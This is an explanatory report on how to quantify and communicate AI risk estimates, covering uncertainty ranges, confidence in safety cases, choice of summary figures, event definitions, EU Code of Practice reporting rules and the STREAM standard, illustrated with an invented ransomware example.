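Assessors can also give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, they might put the chance that an AI system gives inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. This means they consider the event at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

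Wilson and colleagues found that only one of 21 common measures of fairness in hiring tools could express uncertainty as a probability, and that 75% of results included no estimate of variability. Leaving out variability can hide unfair outcomes. Under a US rule of thumb, hiring is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A tool with an average ratio of 85% appears to pass, but if the ratio varies between uses with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 16% of uses fail. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31% fail.

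### Why certainty shrinks in a safety case

A developer can make a safety case instead of estimating damage. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident a reader should be in the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

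One small part of the argument is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the developer shuts the system down within another day. Each claim needs evidence and a reason to trust that evidence, which makes six components. The seventh is that the three claims together are enough to support the conclusion.

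For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the seven components probabilities between 60% and 90%. If the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is their product:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 17%

A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each component, which are 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 20%. They total 150%, so the lower bound on overall confidence is zero. Reaching 95% overall confidence by either method would require a probability of about 99.3% for each component. A full safety case has many more components, and with 50 of them, each 99% certain, the product is only 61%.

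The same calculations give an attack with many steps a low probability of success, and they rely just as heavily on the assumption of independence. All three claims might depend on the same team and budget, and would then tend to hold or fail together. With the probabilities above, the confidence that all three hold could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how the doubts are related. The upper limit is the probability of the least certain claim.

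Multiplication also penalises thoroughness, because every additional claim lowers the product. A developer who spells out 50 assumptions appears less safe than one who mentions seven and ignores the rest. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, lets assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but this brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was meant to limit.

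A developer can gain confidence in a claim by supporting it with two separate arguments. If each argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and their flaws are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. Two arguments based on the same benchmark would add much less confidence, because they could share its flaws.

It is hard to be confident that a system poses no cyber risk, so the developer can also make a more modest claim, such as that the yearly chance of more than $1 billion in damage is below 1%. It may be easier to be confident in this weaker claim, which is also more informative because it defines "unacceptable". Barrett and colleagues conclude that the overall percentage is more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as an absolute level of confidence.

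One suggestion is to give executives who decide on a release a chart that rates the evidence, reasoning, scientific agreement and numerical confidence separately. Another is to describe a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, since the second wording tends to make people accept more risk.

### Mean, median or upper bound

When the range is lopsided, whether a risk looks acceptable can depend on which summary figure is used. In the ransomware example, the sensitivity analysis found an uncertainty factor of 7.6 for the $38.9 million estimate. Suppose that $38.9 million is the median and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

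| Summary figure | Yearly damage |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the 95% range | $5 million |
| Median | $39 million |
| Mean | $66 million |
| 95th percentile | $213 million |
| Upper end of the 95% range | $295 million |

If a regulator sets a limit of $100 million a year, the system meets it when judged by the median or the mean, but not when judged by the 95th percentile. The true average has an 18% chance of exceeding the limit.

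Jackson and colleagues argue that the right figure depends on how it will be used. Setting or enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound, while a lower bound or a rough indication of direction may be enough to rank precautions or find the main uncertainties.

| Use | What to report | In the ransomware example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a risk against a limit | An upper bound, such as the 95th percentile | $213 million |
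| Deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost | The mean damage it would prevent | Half of $66 million for faster detection |
| Ranking defences | The effect of each defence under the same assumptions | Faster detection cuts damage by half, stricter login checks by a quarter |
| Choosing the next test | Each factor's share of the uncertainty, and the cost of reducing it | Number of attackers: 47% |

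The choice of summary figure matters least when ranking defences, because a defence that halves the damage halves the median, the mean and the upper bound. An analyst choosing the next test needs to know where the uncertainty comes from, and no single summary figure shows that.

An analyst should take the upper bound from the distribution of the total rather than combine the upper bounds of the inputs. Setting all six factors to the top of their ranges gives damage of $3.2 billion a year, more than ten times the upper end of the 95% range for the total. If the factors' errors are independent, the chance of damage that high is about 1 in 100,000.

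*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that a company could report a probability of zero for any harm it has not observed, which would give it a reason to collect less data. Reporting an upper bound on the probability reverses this incentive, because the company can lower the bound only by running more trials without a failure.

Even a correct mean can give too little weight to rare disasters, since a tiny probability can make an enormous harm look mild on average. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour a "severity-first" approach, which they think the EU's AI Act already implies. A regulator first identifies the systems that could do severe harm, then estimates probabilities only for those. This approach requires reports to state severity separately from the expected loss.

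### Defining the event

A forecast of a 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that the forecaster expects rain for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Gasiola and colleagues use this example to show that a probability means little until someone defines the event.

In the ransomware example, criminals with AI make 1,440 attempts a year, and about 130 succeed. Suppose they choose their victims evenly from 100,000 companies and hit no company twice.

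| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular attempt succeeds | 9% |
| A particular company suffers a successful attack this year | 0.13% |
| At least one company suffers a successful attack this year | Almost 100% |

All three figures are correct and describe the same crimes. An AI developer that wanted to play down the risk could publish the second, and a campaigner could publish the third. The gap is even wider for chatbots. If one conversation in a billion leads to serious harm, the risk per conversation is negligible, but a billion conversations a year carry a 63% chance of at least one such harm.

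Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a company picks the interpretation that puts its system in a lower category. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. At a minimum, a report should state who or what is at risk, over what period, how much harm counts, and whether the figure covers all the damage or only what AI adds. Changing only how much harm counts can change the estimate about thirtyfold, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts.

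### What the EU code requires

Developers of the most advanced AI systems can voluntarily use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its drafters state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the safety rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk they identify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this estimate should draw on the findings from tests and risk modelling. The code accepts a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages and euros. It doesn't define "unlikely" as a percentage, so two companies could use the word for risks whose probabilities differ a hundredfold.

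The code has stricter requirements for uncertainty. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for later gains in ability, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguard failures. The code doesn't specify how large this margin must be. In the ransomware example, if tests underestimate each step's probability by a fifth, the true risk is 1.95 times the estimate. To allow for an error of that size, a company facing a limit of $100 million would have to keep its estimate below about $51 million.

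Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision. The report must explain the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company ran its tests, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Separately, the company must estimate when it will have a system that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its systems has reached, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind that estimate.

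These rules cover the strength of the evidence better than the range. A company could meet them with a one-word estimate if it explained its reasons in detail. The AI Act itself offers little more guidance. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines.

### How developers report

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty. Readers cannot tell from the rating alone whether Anthropic's best guess had risen or only the range around it had widened.

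A wider range can justify a higher rating. Suppose the median estimate of a yearly risk stays at 1 in 100,000, but the uncertainty factor grows from 10 to 100. On the same bell-curve assumption, the mean rises eightfold, from about 2 in 100,000 to 16 in 100,000. Readers could see this if the report gave both the median and the range.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns ability, so the statement that Astra reached it gives a reader no probability or range for the damage.

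Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish test results in documents called model cards or system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that these documents often omit basic details of how the company ran a test and how the result affected its judgement. For example, OpenAI's report on o3 used a published biology test but replaced its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers cannot compare the score with earlier ones unless they know exactly what OpenAI changed.

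STREAM is a proposed reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Many of its 28 criteria would let a reader check for a particular error.

| What STREAM asks a report to state | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks, number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | Random error |
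| Exact version tested, active safeguards and elicitation methods | Under-elicitation |
| How the testers wrote the grading criteria and checked their quality | Faulty tasks |
| How people performed, and who they were | Whether "better than experts" means much |
| Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Whether the test could have changed the conclusion |

STREAM also calls for the report to state what evidence would prove the company's conclusion wrong, and whether the company wrote this down before testing. Other criteria cover disagreements over the results and how long staff had to interpret them before release. A reader should trust a conclusion less if staff had two days to reach it than if they had two months.

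When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues favoured a similar arrangement for risk models, with general findings open to everyone and detailed scenarios and values reserved for trusted experts.

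STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria with a saturated benchmark that provides little information about real attacks. It also covers reporting only up to the test result, so the steps from there to a yearly risk estimate need their own documentation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. McCaslin and colleagues think that extending STREAM to cyber tests would be fairly straightforward.

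### Do numbers create false precision?

Touzet and colleagues, like critics of numerical estimates, worry that readers will trust a precise-looking figure too much. Readers may also repeat the figure without its range, or treat a small year-to-year change as a trend.

Supporters reply that words are just as uncertain, but the uncertainty is harder to see. Two readers can agree that a risk is "low" when one takes it to be 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. They would see their disagreement immediately if each had to write down a number. Barrett and colleagues likewise object that qualitative ratings leave practitioners a lot of room for interpretation.

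A risk estimate should have only as many digits as the evidence supports. With an uncertainty factor of 7.6, "about $40 million" is as informative as "$38.9 million" and less misleading. The range should appear in the same sentence as the estimate, or right after it, so that people who quote one are more likely to quote the other.

For loss of control, analysts have no baseline, so a precise 95% range would be a guess added to an already doubtful estimate. It is more honest to give a range spanning a factor of ten or a hundred and to state plainly that the knowledge behind it is weak. Such a range is still more useful than rating the risk "low", because later evidence can show that the range was wrong.

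### A model statement

The statement below applies these rules to the invented ransomware example. It defines the event, gives the range with the estimate, and describes the strength of the evidence in a separate paragraph.

> If criminals can use this AI system without safeguards, the median estimate of damage from ransomware attacks on mid-sized companies is about $40 million a year, with a 95% range from $5 million to $300 million and a mean of about $65 million. Without AI, the estimate is $10 million. These figures describe the long-run yearly average, so damage in a single year could fall outside the range. The evidence is weak. Experts estimated the number of attackers and attempts, and used benchmark scores to estimate the chance of success at each step. The damage per attack comes from incomplete crime records, adjusted by the same experts. The number of attackers accounts for almost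 half of the uncertainty. The range assumes that errors in the inputs are independent, and would be wider if they share a cause. The weakest assumption is that higher profits will not attract more criminals. If the number of attackers grows in line with revenue, the median rises to about $90 million. The median would also rise, to about $75 million, if a retest with better tools raised the chance of success at every step by a quarter. It would fall to about $20 million if police records showed 60 active attackers instead of 120.
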